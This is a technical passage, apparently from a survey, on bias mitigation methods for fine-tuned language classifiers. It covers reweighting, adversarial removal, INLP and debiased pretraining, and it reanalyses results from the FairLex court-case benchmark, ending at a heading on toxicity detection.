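$$\min_{W} \frac{1}{|\hat{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \hat{D}} \ell(W; f(x), y) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

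Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers the frozen model uses to represent a text, and $W$ holds the new layer's weights. The penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero, so the classifier drops unneeded features. For the smaller BERT model and two labels, $W$ has only 1,536 weights, which take minutes to fit once the developer has computed $f(x)$ for each text. DFR thus ends with a classifier on a frozen encoder that has already been fine-tuned on the task.

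To build $\hat{D}$, Kirichenko and colleagues take all the validation examples from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each other group. They repeat this ten times and average the resulting weights, which uses more of the data. For toxic comments, where groups overlap, they assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it. They found that held-out examples work much better than examples the model has trained on.

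DFR minimises an average over balanced groups, so like the counting methods it doesn't directly target the worst group or the gap. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) stresses that the second stage requires a group-balanced set free of the misleading pattern, and the smallest group limits how large that set can be. Retraining the last layer also can't make up for features the model never learned. In the hardest of the artificial image tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, the real task was to tell cars from trucks, but a simple shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training. Retraining the last layer no longer recovered good performance on the worst group in that test.

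### The methods compared

In the table, "target" is what the training procedure acts on directly. Tuning any of these methods for worst-group performance shifts it somewhat towards the worst group and requires group labels on the validation data.

| Method | Objective | Target | Group labels required for training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | Average loss on a smaller, balanced dataset | Neither | All examples | Discards most of the data if one cell is small |
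| Balanced sampling and reweighting | Average loss with groups or cells weighted equally | Neither | All examples | Weights depend on size and not difficulty; extreme for tiny cells |
| Group DRO | Highest group loss | Worst group | All examples | A noisy group can dominate; losses of other groups don't count |
| V-REx | Average loss plus variance of group losses | Gap | All examples | Can favour a model that is worse for every group |
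| IRM | Group losses plus a penalty when the best classifier differs between groups | Neither | All examples | Penalty can vanish while misleading features remain |
| FairBatch | Smallest difference in loss between groups with the same label | Gap | All examples | No guarantee for neural networks; approximate with many groups |
| Equal-opportunity penalties | Average loss plus differences in loss between cells | Gap | All examples | Strong penalties train against better-served cells |
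| Just Train Twice | Average loss with a first model's errors repeated | Worst group, through tuning | None, but needed for validation | Depends on stopping the first model at the right time |
| Deep feature reweighting | Average loss of a new last layer on balanced data | Neither | A small balanced set | Cannot add features that the model has not learned |

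## How do methods that hide group membership work, and does hiding it help?

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. A second family of methods tries to remove information about group membership from the representation $f(x)$, the list of numbers that an encoder produces for a text $x$. The reasoning is that a classifier can't treat women and men differently if its input doesn't distinguish them.

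### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal puts two classifiers on top of one encoder. The first, $h$, predicts the task label $y$. The second, called the adversary, $a$, predicts the group $g$. Training rewards the encoder for helping the first and hindering the second:

$$\min_{f,\,h}\; \max_{a}\;\; \ell\big(h(f(x)), y\big) - \lambda\, \ell\big(a(f(x)), g\big)$$

Both losses are averages over the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the group matters relative to the task. Because of the minus sign, maximising over $a$ gives the adversary as low a loss as possible, while minimising over $f$ pushes that loss up. (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, print a plus sign here, but the method they describe requires a minus.) Training alternates between two updates:

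1. Hold the encoder fixed and improve the adversary's predictions of the group.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and change the encoder and task classifier so that the task loss falls and the adversary's loss rises.

The developer discards the adversary afterwards, so the finished classifier, unlike its training, requires no group labels.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. An adversary that gives the right group a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that can only guess has a loss of about 0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, an encoder that reveals the group and has a task loss of 0.30 scores 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. An encoder that hides the group and has a task loss of 0.50 scores 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. Training minimizes this score, so it pushes the encoder toward hiding the group, even at a higher task loss. The task loss is still an average, so adversarial removal, like balancing,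 does not directly target the gap or the worst group.

Hiding group membership can also remove information that the task needs. Jin and colleagues used adversarial removal to hide which groups a post mentions from hate speech classifiers, and got degenerate classifiers. A likely reason is that hate speech usually names its target, so an encoder that hides the target also hides much of the evidence that a post is hateful.

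### Several adversaries, or repeated projection

The encoder only has to defeat the adversary it trains against. If that adversary relies on pronouns, the encoder may learn to hide pronouns and leave other clues in place, and a new classifier trained later could use them. Diverse adversarial training addresses this with several adversaries. As Han and colleagues describe it in their comparison of eight methods, a constraint keeps the adversaries orthogonal to one another, so that they pick up different aspects of the representation. With $k$ adversaries, and with $U_i$ for the features that adversary $i$ computes from a batch of texts, one can write their side of the training as

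$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_k}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell\big(a_i(f(x)), g\big) + \beta \sum_{i<j} \left\lVert U_i^{\top} U_j \right\rVert^2$$

The last term is zero when no two adversaries have overlapping features, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The encoder then has to raise the loss of all $k$ adversaries at once.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces this contest with geometry. It starts from an encoder that has finished training:

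1. Compute $f(x)$ for every training text.
2. Train a linear classifier, with weights $u$, to predict the group from $f(x)$.
3. Remove the direction $u$ from every representation by multiplying it by $P = I - \dfrac{u u^{\top}}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the projected representations, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.
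5. Train the task classifier on what remains.

Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and let a text have the representation $(2, 1)$. Its component along $u$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2u$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose component along $u$ is zero. Every text's component along $u$ is removed in the same way, so the first group classifier now gives all texts the same score. The smaller BERT model's representations have 768 dimensions, and each round removes one when there are two groups.

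INLP only hides group membership from linear classifiers. If one group's texts have values near 0 on some feature and the other group's have values near 1 or −1, no single cut-off separates the groups, but a classifier with one hidden layer can. The projection also removes any task information that lies along $u$. If "nurse" and "woman" point in similar directions, removing the "woman" direction also removes some of the information about "nurse".

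INLP's simplicity can help when data are scarce. Han and colleagues used a small set of Facebook posts to predict how positive human raters had found each post, with the author's gender as the protected attribute. INLP raised the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.63 to 0.70, and reduced the difference in correlation between the genders from about 0.15 to 0.11. The overall gain was large enough that the worse-served gender probably gained too. Han and colleagues suggest that a linear method suits a small dataset and that the deeper methods overfitted.

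### Why hiding the group need not equalise errors

Equal opportunity compares people who share a correct label, but a plain adversary never sees that label. It pushes towards a representation that is independent of the group overall,

$$f(x) \perp G \qquad \text{whereas equal opportunity requires} \qquad \hat{Y} \perp G \mid Y$$

and the first condition doesn't imply the second.

In the earlier example of 1,000 biographies, 40 women and 160 men are surgeons, and 720 women and 80 men are nurses. If the representation contains no information about gender, any classifier on top of it must label the same share of women and men as surgeons, a condition called demographic parity. If that share is 20%, the true share of surgeons in the data, the classifier labels 152 of the 760 women and 48 of the 240 men as surgeons. It could find all 40 women surgeons but at most 48 of the 160 men, so the true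 positive rates could be 100% for women and 30% for men. Perfect hiding therefore rules out a perfect predictor in this example.

Error rates can differ between groups after gender is hidden, even when every occupation is equally common in both. Suppose that half the women and half the men are surgeons, and that the representation is a single yes-or-no signal that matches the correct label for 95% of men and 70% of women. The signal is "yes" for half of each group, so an adversary can't predict gender from it better than chance. But the classifier identifies 95% of the male surgeons and only 70% of the female surgeons. The encoder has learned less about how women's biographies express their occupation, and hiding gender doesn't correct that.

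One remedy is to train a separate adversary for each correct label. An adversary that sees only surgeons could identify gender correctly 62.5% of the time, because "yes" is more common among the men. The encoder can defeat this adversary by improving the signal for women, or by levelling down, which means making the signal for men as unreliable as the one for women.

Separate adversaries also need enough data for each label. In the version of the biographies dataset that Han and colleagues used, the training set has 911 rappers, only 88 of them women. An adversary for that label would be right 90% of the time by always predicting "man", so it would give the encoder little training signal. Plain adversaries avoid this problem by pooling all labels, but Han and colleagues point out that a strong imbalance between the groups can skew them as well. In their comparison, methods that hide the group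 balanced accuracy and fairness less well than the other methods on tweets, but adversaries did well on biographies.

### Can one representation be fair for every task?

Hiding the group would be especially useful if someone could do it once. A trusted party could publish a cleaned representation, and any classifier that others built on it would be fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that this is impossible in general. Their fairness criterion is equalised odds, under which two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. They consider two different yes-or-no tasks on the same population, where at least one task has a different share of positive labels in each group. No representation can then satisfy all of these conditions:

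1. Every classifier that one could build on it satisfies equalised odds for the first task.
2. Every such classifier also satisfies equalised odds for the second task.
3. It allows perfect accuracy on both tasks.

To see why, suppose that 60% of the men and 20% of the women in a set of biographies are surgeons, and that half of each gender speak French, whatever their occupation. By the third condition, the representation must contain enough information to identify surgeons perfectly. Someone could therefore build a classifier that identifies surgeons and use it to "predict" who speaks French. Its true positive rate would be 60% for French-speaking men and 20% for French-speaking women, which violates the second condition. The general proof runs along the same lines: the correct answers to each task are themselves a classifier for the other, and both can be fair only if the positive shares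 are equal across groups. (There is one exception that the theorem's wording omits. A task and its exact opposite, such as "surgeon" and "not a surgeon", can share a fair representation, namely the correct label itself.)

In the theorem, a representation guarantees fairness only if every possible classifier built on it is fair, including a foolish or malicious one like the French predictor. An honest developer could still build a perfect French classifier on the same representation, and it would be fair. The theorem rules out a representation that is useful for several tasks and makes unfairness impossible in all of them, but it doesn't rule out one tailored to a single known task.

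Lechner and colleagues also show that a feature can't be judged in isolation. In one of their examples, with twelve people, the most accurate classifier wrongly accepts one unqualified person from each group. Adding a feature that on its own reveals nothing about group or label allows the classifier to correct one of those two errors. The false positive rate then falls from 33% to zero in one group and stays at 33% in the other. This creates a gap between the groups although nobody is worse off, and deleting the feature would close the gap by bringing back the error.

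### Does mitigation survive later fine-tuning?

Jin and colleagues tested a more modest version of the same hope. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on one labelled dataset with a bias mitigation algorithm. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset in the ordinary way, without mitigation or group labels. One algorithm was adversarial removal. The other, explanation regularisation, penalises the model for relying on a list of words $\mathcal{W}$, such as "Muslim" or words typical of African-American English:

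$$\ell + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap \mathcal{W}} \phi(w, x)^2$$

Here $\phi(w, x)$ is the change in the model's prediction when word $w$ is removed from the text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Most of their measures are gaps, but two are the model's accuracy on harmless text. One uses harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention a group. The other uses tweets that are probably in African-American English. They treat all of these tweets as harmless, having checked a sample by hand and found 93% clearly non-toxic. In the table, the hate-speech rows use explanation regularisation and the tweet row uses adversarial removal.

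| First dataset → second dataset | Harmless text tested | Ordinary fine-tuning on second dataset only | First stage without mitigation | First stage with mitigation | Mitigation on second dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront forum → Gab posts | News sentences mentioning a group | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
| Gab posts → Stormfront forum | News sentences mentioning a group | 73.1% | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
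| Tweets → other tweets | African-American English tweets | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 77.5% |

The first row is weak evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning varied by about 7 points (one standard deviation) between runs. In the second row, the extra training data alone produced about half of the 8-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The tweet result is the clearest, because the gain is 2.5 points, the runs barely varied, and overall accuracy on the second dataset hardly changed. But little of that gain should be credited to the adversary, because a cruder technique reached 81.0% by zeroing the model's initial representations of words typical of African-American English between the two stages.

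The benefit didn't always carry over. Jin and colleagues split one tweet dataset in half and used one half for each stage. Accuracy on African-American English tweets was 71.1% with adversarial removal in the first stage, compared with 73.6% with ordinary fine-tuning on the second half alone. Training on biographies and then on a pronoun task (working out whom a pronoun refers to) left a gender gap of 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 points after training on the pronoun task alone. Combining mitigation for several attributes in the first stage also gave unstable results. With one combination, five of six runs failed to produce a usable model for the pronoun task.

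On the tweets, freezing the encoder after the first stage lowered accuracy on African-American English from 81.2% to 64.8% and overall accuracy from 91.2% to 83.3%. Freezing should have preserved the benefit if the benefit came from the cleaned representation. It also hurt when the second dataset was Stormfront. When the second dataset was Gab, it helped with harmless news sentences but worsened hate-speech detection. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less expressive, which makes the model prone to simple, misleading patterns. For explanation regularisation, they found that further training after the first stage did little to increase the model's reliance on group words, which is a different mechanism from hiding the group.

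### Debiasing the pretrained model itself

One can also intervene before any task training. Researchers distinguish intrinsic bias, meaning associations inside the pretrained model, from extrinsic or application bias, meaning differences in how the fine-tuned classifier treats groups. A common intrinsic measure is an association test. For a word with representation $v$, let $s(v)$ be its average cosine similarity to female words minus its average similarity to male words. Given stereotypically female words $X_f$, such as "nurse", and stereotypically male words $X_m$, such as "engineer", the effect size is

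$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{v \in X_f}\, s(v) - \text{mean}_{v \in X_m}\, s(v)}{\text{std}_{v \in X_f \cup X_m}\, s(v)}$$

and zero means no association. The version for contextual language models is called SEAT. Another measure, the log probability bias score (LPBS), compares how likely the model is to fill the blank in "_ is a doctor" with "he" and with "she", after correcting for how likely each word is in general.

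In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested whether lower intrinsic bias leads to fairer classifiers. They started with three debiased versions of the larger BERT model. Context-debias retrains the model so that the representations of words like "nurse" are orthogonal to those of gender words. Sent-debias subtracts a gender direction from the model's output, much as INLP does. Counterfactual pretraining adds copies of the training text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. They then fine-tuned each version in the standard way to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments about women or men.

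| Version of BERT | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Biographies: gap in true positive rate | Toxicity: accuracy on comments about women | Toxicity: accuracy on comments about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 1.30 | 13.5 points | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 14.0 points | 89.5% | 93.1% |
| Sent-debias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 13.2 points | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Counterfactual pretraining | 1.15 | 0.41 | 13.2 points | 90.2% | 93.2% |

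The intrinsic measures give conflicting results. Context-debias appears very successful on SEAT but unsuccessful on LPBS, and the reverse is true of Sent-debias. Neither measure predicts task results. The gap on biographies changes by at most about half a point, which is less than its standard deviation of 2 to 3 points across test splits. Accuracy on comments about women, the worse-served group, changes by at most 0.6 points. But with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, Sent-debias lowered that accuracy from 89.4% to 76.5% on average, with large differences between splits.

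Part of the explanation is that debiasing can hide gender from a measure without removing it from the model. Tokpo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise gender from the representations of words like "she" and "father", then applied it to stereotyped words like "nurse" and "engineer". Its predictions matched the stereotype 78% of the time with the original BERT and 76% after Sent-debias, although its average confidence above chance fell from 0.20 to 0.02. Fine-tuning can amplify even a weak signal like this if it helps to predict the label.

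Changing the task data had more effect. When Tokpo and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the toxic comments to the fine-tuning data, the gap in false positive rates fell from 11.8 to 6.5 points with the original BERT. But accuracy fell for both groups, from 89.6% to 89.2% on comments about women and from 93.4% to 92.0% on comments about men. The accuracy gap narrowed because accuracy fell more on comments about men, where it had been higher.

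Tokpo and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Ryan Steed and colleagues also found that intrinsic bias in RoBERTa contributed little to bias in later classification. Tokpo and colleagues object that the experiment measured Sent-debias with a form of LPBS that doesn't suit that method, but they reach a similar conclusion. The evidence shows that a developer can't use an intrinsic score in place of a test on the task, though earlier results on the link were inconsistent, so intrinsic bias may still matter in some cases.

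### What stereotype scores leave out

Methods still appear with intrinsic scores as their only evidence of fairness. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, adapt the idea behind Group DRO to language models. Their method, RobustDebias, sorts sentences into automatically discovered groups and trains on the largest losses in each. The training task is to predict masked words in sentences about people, and the tests are SEAT and two collections of stereotypes. One of these, StereoSet, records how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to an anti-stereotyped one, with 50% as the ideal. After ordinary training on the same sentences, BERT preferred the stereotype 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.3% after RobustDebias. StereoSet's combined score multiplies the percentage of sensible completions, $\text{LMS}$, by closeness to that ideal:

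$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

where $\text{SS}$ is the percentage of stereotyped choices. It rose from 68.4 to 81.5.

These are clear improvements in what StereoSet measures. But the main experiments by Gandhi and colleagues include no task with correct labels for people in different groups, so they don't measure outcomes such as the true positive rate for women or the error rate for Muslims. The demographic categories used in training are also topics, such as gender, race and religion, rather than groups. A lower loss on sentences about gender needn't mean that the model handles sentences about women as well as sentences about men.

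Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks, such as judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, using eight debiasing methods from their software package, *FairLangProc*. They report task scores alongside a test of how strongly the model associates men with mathematics and women with the arts. Every method brought the average association closer to zero than the 0.244 measured after ordinary fine-tuning. The method they single out as especially appealing, a regulariser that spreads the model's attention over more of the text, reduced the average association to 0.049 and raised the average task score from 77.4 to 78.8.

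Both averages are misleading. The association scores for the attention method range from −0.762 on one task to 0.349 on another, so positive and negative values cancel out. Their average absolute value is 0.247, practically the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain in task performance comes entirely from one task on which ordinary fine-tuning scored 38.0%. Without that task, the averages are 81.6 for the attention method and 81.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions would require repeated runs and more tuning. Repeated runs still wouldn't allow a comparison of performance between groups, because each task score pools test examples from all groups.

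## What happened when the methods were tested on court cases?

*FairLex* is one of the few benchmarks with published worst-group scores for several bias mitigation algorithms. Chalkidis and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on four collections of court cases, both in the ordinary way and with each of five such algorithms. In 35 of the 50 comparisons, the worst-group score was lower with the algorithm than with ordinary fine-tuning.

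### Four courts and ten attributes

| Court | What the model predicts | Training cases | Test cases | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Which of 10 articles of the human rights convention a state violated, if any | 9,000 (2001–2016) | 1,000 (2017–2019) | Defendant state, applicant's gender, applicant's age |
| US Supreme Court | Which of 14 topics an opinion concerns | 7,400 (1946–1982) | 931 (1991–2016) | Type of respondent, direction of the decision |
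| Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland | Whether the court approves or dismisses a request | 59,700 (2000–2014) | 17,400 (2017–2020) | Language, legal area, region |
| Chinese criminal courts | Length of the prison term, in six bands | 80,000 (2013–2017) | 12,000 (2018) | Defendant's gender, region |

Only the three attributes for gender and age are demographic in the usual sense. "Defendant state" separates cases against Central and Eastern European governments from cases against other European governments. The US attributes are the kind of respondent (a person, public entity, organisation or facility) and whether a database of the court's decisions labels the outcome liberal or conservative. The rest concern where a case came from, the language of the decision, or the area of law. A low score on public law may only mean that public law cases are hard to predict, and it doesn't necessarily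 disadvantage any social group.

All four datasets are split by date, so the models are trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. A court or law firm would use such a model the same way. Splitting by date also makes the task harder, because the mix of outcomes changes over the years.

### A small model for long documents

Some of the documents run to 6,000 word pieces or more, and BERT-type models usually read at most 512 at a time. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model:

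1. A small BERT-type encoder turns each paragraph into a list of numbers, without seeing the other paragraphs.
2. A second, two-layer network adjusts each paragraph's numbers in light of the paragraphs around it.
3. For each position in the list, the model keeps the highest value found in any paragraph, which gives one list for the whole document.
4. A final layer turns this list into predictions.

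The encoder has 6 layers and represents a paragraph with 384 numbers, half as many as the smaller BERT model uses. Before fine-tuning, Chalkidis and colleagues pretrained it further on the text of each dataset's training cases.

The five alternatives are group-balanced sampling, adversarial removal, Group DRO, IRM and V-REx. The last four also use balanced batches, so each adds something to group-balanced sampling. Chalkidis and colleagues applied every method to one attribute at a time and averaged results over five training runs. They scored each group by macro-F1 and measured the gap between groups as the standard deviation of the group scores, which is half the difference when there are two groups.

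### Worst-group scores

The first three columns of numbers describe ordinary fine-tuning (ERM). The other five give the worst group's macro-F1 under each alternative.

| Attribute | ERM average | ERM gap | ERM worst | Balanced sampling | Adversarial removal | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe: defendant state | 53.2 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 47.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
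| Europe: gender | 57.5 | 3.1 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| Europe: age | 54.1 | 5.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| US: respondent type | 75.1 | 4.0 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| US: decision direction | 78.1 | 1.6 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 40.3 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Switzerland: language | 67.8 | 2.1 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 59.0 | 69.9 | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| Switzerland: legal area | 69.4 | 9.6 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
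| Switzerland: region | 69.7 | 2.9 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 62.4 |
| China: gender | 60.2 | 0.6 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.9 | 55.7 | 58.3 |
| China: region | 59.3 | 3.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 54.4 |

Ten of the 15 improvements are on the European data, where all five methods helped the worst group when cases were grouped by defendant state. The other three datasets had 5 improvements in 35 comparisons. Only two of those exceed one point, both in the Swiss cases grouped by language. No method helped the worst group in the Chinese data. The methods helped about as often for the three demographic attributes (5 of 15 comparisons) as for the other attributes (10 of 35).

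Averaging over the ten attributes gives the following changes relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

| Method | Average score | Gap | Worst-group score | Attributes with a better worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | −0.49 | −0.24 | −0.17 | 4 of 10 |
| Adversarial removal | −8.68 | +0.35 | −8.84 | 1 of 10 |
| Group DRO | −1.51 | −0.79 | −0.28 | 4 of 10 |
| IRM | −1.13 | −0.27 | −0.52 | 3 of 10 |
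| V-REx | −0.89 | −0.44 | −0.51 | 3 of 10 |

On average, four of the five methods reduced the gap, but all five lowered the worst group's score. Adversarial removal did far worse than the others, mainly because of two very bad results on the US cases.

Chalkidis and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the specialised methods lower the average score by a mean of 0.17 points and the worst-group score by 0.78. These figures don't match their results, which give mean losses of 2.54 and 2.06 points over all 50 comparisons, or about 1.0 and 0.4 without adversarial removal. Their conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning does about as well as the specialised methods or better holds with any of these figures.

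### Where the gap and the worst group part ways

The gap narrowed in 27 of the 50 comparisons, and in 13 of those 27 the worst group's score fell.

On the same Swiss cases, Group DRO raised the worst group's score when the groups were languages but lowered it when they were legal areas. With languages, the worst group rose from 65.0 to 69.9, the average rose from 67.8 to 70.5, and the gap fell from 2.1 to 0.6. With legal areas, the worst group fell from 56.9 to 52.6. The gap still narrowed, from 9.6 to 5.6, because the other three areas lost far more, about 14 points on average.

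In the most extreme case, adversarial removal on the US decision direction halved the gap between the groups, from 1.6 to 0.8, but the worst group's score fell from 76.6 to 40.3. The resulting classifier was nearly useless for both groups compared with the ordinary one.

A weak model can have a small gap without any mitigation. Chalkidis and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on word and phrase counts. When cases were grouped by defendant state, its gap was 3.0, compared with 8.3 for the language model, but its worst group scored 43.8, about a point lower than the language model's.

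### Three possible causes of the gaps

Chalkidis and colleagues tested three explanations for why ordinary fine-tuning serves some groups worse: their size, changes in outcomes over time, and hard classes.

If group size caused the differences in performance, the group with the fewest training cases should do worst. Chalkidis and colleagues found this for 4 of the 10 attributes: defendant state, age, Swiss language and Swiss region. Defendant gender in China would be a fifth, but women score only 0.2 points below men. Picking the worst group at random would match the smallest for about 3.4 of the 10 attributes, since many have only two or three groups. Public law is the largest Swiss legal area, with 31% of the cases, but has the lowest score, 56.9. Criminal law has fewer cases and scores 83.4. Chalkidis and colleagues cite a suggestion by Joel Niklaus and colleagues, who built the Swiss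 dataset, that Swiss criminal judgments are more uniform and so easier to predict.

To examine changes over time, they measured how much the mix of correct labels differed between each group's training and test cases, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same. The divergence didn't track performance. Among European applicants, those over 65 had the largest shift (0.32) but scored 10 points higher than those aged 35 or under, whose shift was 0.19. Swiss public law had practically no shift.

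The third explanation is that some groups contain more cases from the class the model handles worst. This fits the defendant state well, since that class makes up 57% of the test cases against the worse-served states and 7% of the others. Chalkidis and colleagues found clear differences of this kind for three attributes and report a link with low performance in two. One of those two is the US decision direction, but there conservative decisions contain more of the hardest class (17% against 8%) and still have the higher score (80.8 against 76.2). It is also not obvious how having more cases from a hard class would lower a group's score, since macro-F1 gives every class the same weight however common it is.

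They also asked whether one attribute's gap might really come from another. Public law accounts for about 42% of the Swiss cases in the worst-served region, labelled "Federation", and 27% of those from Eastern Switzerland, the best-served. Comparing the two regions within each area of law removes this difference:

| Cases | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Switzerland | 55.9 | 87.0 |
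| Federation | 54.5 | 72.8 |
| In French | 57.4 | 82.4 |
| In Italian | 56.2 | 69.4 |

Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that the overlap doesn't explain the gaps, since the order of the groups stays the same. But the gaps vary widely, from almost zero in public law to 13–14 points in criminal law. Someone who wanted to help Italian speakers would do better to look at criminal cases than to reweight all Italian ones.

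The researchers suggest that the algorithms failed because such methods work in controlled experiments but not where groups and labels are both unbalanced and shift over time. They didn't run the methods on balanced or randomly split versions of the cases, so this remains a guess. There is also some evidence against the part about time, since such shifts don't always make IRM fail, at least when the aim is to help rare labels. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (2022) applied the same family of methods to document classifiers under shifting conditions. IRM beat the approaches based on sampling and did much better on the rare labels.

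### Missing attributes and small groups

The European applicants' gender and age come from automatic searches of the case text for pronouns, words such as "husband", and years of birth. The searches found no usable gender in 3,306 of the 9,000 training cases and no usable age in 2,794, often because a case had several applicants. These cases form their own group in training, so group DRO may put its weight on a group that the reported scores leave out.

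The problem is larger in the test set. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark for large language models that reuses the European cases, found that 47% of them lacked the applicant's gender. It used a language model to infer gender from the judgments, which left 15.1% unknown. If women make up the same share of test cases with a recorded gender as they do in training, the score for women rests on about 120 cases spread over ten articles and a "no violation" class. The US "facility" group probably has fewer than 30 test cases for 14 topics. In groups this small, a few changed predictions can move macro-F1 by several points.

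Chalkidis and colleagues report the averages of their five runs but not how much the runs differed. The baseline is also uncertain. In their main results, the worst group under ordinary fine-tuning scores 44.9 for defendant state and 70.8 for respondent type, but in their analysis of causes it scores 48.7 and 74.9. With the higher baselines, the number of improvements drops from 15 to 10.

### A rerun of the benchmark

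In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, Santosh and Chowdhury (2025) repeated the experiments with the same small models and five new runs for each setting. The table compares the two studies' macro-F1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Group | Chalkidis and colleagues | Santosh and Chowdhury |
|---|---|---|
| Europe: men | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Europe: women | 60.6 | 45.1 |
| US: liberal decisions | 76.2 | 84.3 |
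| US: conservative decisions | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Switzerland: public law | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Switzerland: Italian | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| China: Sichuan | 56.4 | 56.0 |

Mitigation barely changed the lowest group scores in the two large datasets, the Swiss and the Chinese. In the European data, the score for women differs by more than 15 points between the two studies, which also differ on which gender scores lower. Some of this may reflect differences in set-up, such as whether "no violation" counts as a class. Two thirds of the improvements from mitigation were on the European data, and the largest of them was 4.9 points, less than a third of the difference between the studies.

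The effects on the gap did not repeat either. The two studies agree on whether the method narrowed or widened the gap in 23 of the 50 comparisons, about what chance would produce. All five methods narrowed the gap for the defendant state in the first study, but four of them widened it in the second. Adversarial removal, which had collapsed on the US decision direction in the first study with an average score of 41.0, scored 79.9 in the second. Group DRO's success with the Swiss languages held up better, with the gap falling from 3.0 to 1.7.

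Santosh and Chowdhury don't report worst-group scores for the mitigation methods, so the worst group could have improved even where the gap between groups widened. Their averages can't show whether it did, because the baseline average seems to be calculated differently. They give 50.9 for ordinary fine-tuning on the age attribute, but their scores for the three age groups average 47.7.

The way the methods were tuned may have limited their performance in both studies. Santosh and Chowdhury set the strength of every penalty to 0.5 on all datasets. The example configuration that Chalkidis and colleagues published with their code also uses 0.5, and it selects models by overall macro-F1, which gives no extra weight to the worst group.

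### What further pretraining achieved

Santosh and Chowdhury reported every group's score for two versions of ordinary fine-tuning, one starting from a general small model and the other from the model with further pretraining on court cases. The second version raised the worst group's score for nine of the ten attributes, by 3.4 points on average over all ten. The gains were largest in the Chinese data, at 8 to 9 points. The exception was Swiss region, where the worst group lost 2 points. The further pretraining uses no group labels and isn't meant to improve fairness, but it helped the worst group much more consistently than the five fairness methods did.

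*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 large language models on judicial decisions, without fine-tuning them for the task, and found that neither a model's size nor its release date was related to how fairly it treated different groups. The more accurate models often showed more bias.

### Knowing when a prediction is wrong

A lawyer who uses such a classifier might accept its confident predictions and check the rest by hand. This works only if wrong predictions come with less confidence than right ones. Santosh and Chowdhury measure this by pairing every wrong prediction with every right one and counting the pairs in which the wrong one has the higher confidence:

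$$R_f = \frac{\text{pairs in which the wrong prediction is more confident}}{\text{number of right predictions} \times \text{number of wrong predictions}}$$

Zero is ideal, and 50% is no better than chance. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was 10% in cases against Central and Eastern European states and 28% in cases against the other states. Cases against the other states therefore get more wrong predictions, and the model's confidence is also a poorer guide to which predictions are wrong.

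The five mitigation methods mostly increased $R_f$, the share of misordered pairs. Averaged across groups, it was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 42 of 50 comparisons. Six of the eight exceptions involved the age of European applicants or the direction of US decisions. The largest increase, from 23% to 38%, came from Group DRO with Swiss legal areas as the groups.

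## Do the methods help in detecting toxic and hateful comments?

The better mitigation methods raise accuracy on online comments by 7 to 13 percentage points in the worst cell, and experiments by different teams agree on this. Simply balancing toxic and harmless comments during training achieves most of the improvement. On court cases, by contrast, most mitigation attempts did not improve results for the worst-served group.

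### Sixteen overlapping cells

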